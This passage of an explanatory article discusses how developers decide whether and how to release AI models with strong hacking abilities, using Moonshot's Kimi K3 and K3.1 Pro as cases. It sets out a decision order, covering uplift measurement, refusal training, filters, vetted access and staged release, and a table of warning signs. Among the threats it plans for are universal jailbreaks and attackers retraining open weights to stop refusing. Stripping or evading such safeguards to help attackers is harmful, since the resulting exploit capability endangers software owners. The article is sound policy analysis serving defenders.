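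These measures had a modest effect. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting flaws, while a similar version trained without them scored 90.5%, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The predecessor had scored 33%, The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). Removing the material therefore reduced the gain over the predecessor from 57.5 points to 48, or by about a sixth. The reduction was probably this small because writing exploits depends largely on general programming skill.

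Whether this was enough depends on the baseline. Moonshot said it aimed not to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability" with open weights, and it may well have met that aim, since the best closed models are stronger. But developers' safeguards keep criminals from freely using those models for exploits, so the fairer comparison is with the best model criminals could already run without safeguards. If that was Kimi K3, the new release added a great deal to their capabilities even after the removal.

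Moonshot also had a reasonable case for publishing. It argues that open models let more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention, and Hugging Face's experience supports this. Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised processors for Kimi K3, so most novices couldn't run it at home. But they could use it through a hosting company, which might not add any safeguards.

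Removing the material weakens the model for everyone. The hospital's engineer gets the same model as the criminal and can't get the missing ability back by showing an employer's letter. An open-weight developer that wants to give defenders more help has to offer them a separate version and vet the people who ask for it.

Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 through its own servers on 16 July and published the parameters 11 days later. That gap gave it one more chance to change its mind, because until the parameters are published, a developer can still add safeguards or cancel the publication if outside tests go badly. A longer gap would give testers more time, with little inconvenience to people who are happy to use the hosted version.

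### In what order to decide

A developer should settle the questions that limit its other choices first.

1. **Measure uplift.** Compare the model, with its safeguards off, with the best model that attackers can already use freely. If the new one adds nothing dangerous, it needs no special restrictions.
2. **Decide whether to publish the parameters.** This comes early because the developer can't undo it, and because it rules out routing and account checks. The developer should first test a version that it has retrained to stop refusing, since attackers will soon have one.
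3. **Estimate the damage per attacker.** If one success could be catastrophic, even a good filter may let too many people through.
4. **Train the model to refuse.** This costs little compared with the other options and stops most novices, so it makes sense even when a filter does most of the work.
5. **Build the filter and choose the fallback.** The fallback should add little or nothing to what attackers can already get. If the filter isn't ready, the developer should withhold the model and publish the conditions that would end the delay.
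6. **Open vetted access before the general release.** Defenders need time to apply. Commey also suggests an emergency mode for identified responders, so that they don't meet refusals in the middle of an attack.
7. **Test everything together, then widen access in stages.** The tests should concentrate on requests that have already got past one safeguard.

Commey proposes that the developer explain its reasoning in a release memorandum. The memorandum would name the groups affected and the period covered, estimate each group's chance of getting a similar model with and without the release, and give evidence of how well each group could use it. Outsiders could then compare the estimates with what happened. The memorandum would also list the events that should prompt a review of the decision.

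### When to change course

Commey lists four such events: new open weights from abroad, a large fall in the cost of running a model, evidence that people are removing safeguards, and a failure to put promised protections in place. The table adds signs from the 2026 deployments.

| Sign | What has changed | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| An unguarded model reaches the same level | The safeguards no longer keep the ability from attackers | Relax the filter or end the delay, and spend more on repairs |
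| Running an open-weight model gets much cheaper | More attackers can afford many attempts | Estimate again how much the guarded model adds |
| Somebody finds a universal jailbreak that the developer can't block quickly | The filter may fail against everyone who learns of it | Limit the affected abilities to vetted users until a fix works |
| The developer wants to upgrade the fallback | The weaker answer may become dangerous | Test the new fallback on the blocked task first |
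| Flaws pile up without patches during a delay | More time alone protects few people | Pay for people to write and test patches |
| Honest users keep hitting the same block | The filter or the vetting is too strict | Retrain the classifier or widen vetted access |

Two of these signs had already appeared by the summer of 2026. On one of Irregular's tests of long cyberattacks, every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models began solving tasks in early 2026, and Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 could too. Costs were also falling. Commey cites AISI's estimates for one long attempt at breaking into a simulated network: about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one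 with Opus. The models aren't equally good, but repeated attempts may make up for the difference.

A developer also has to be able to act quickly on a warning sign without cutting off all users, which Anthropic had to do in June when the US government restricted Fable 5.
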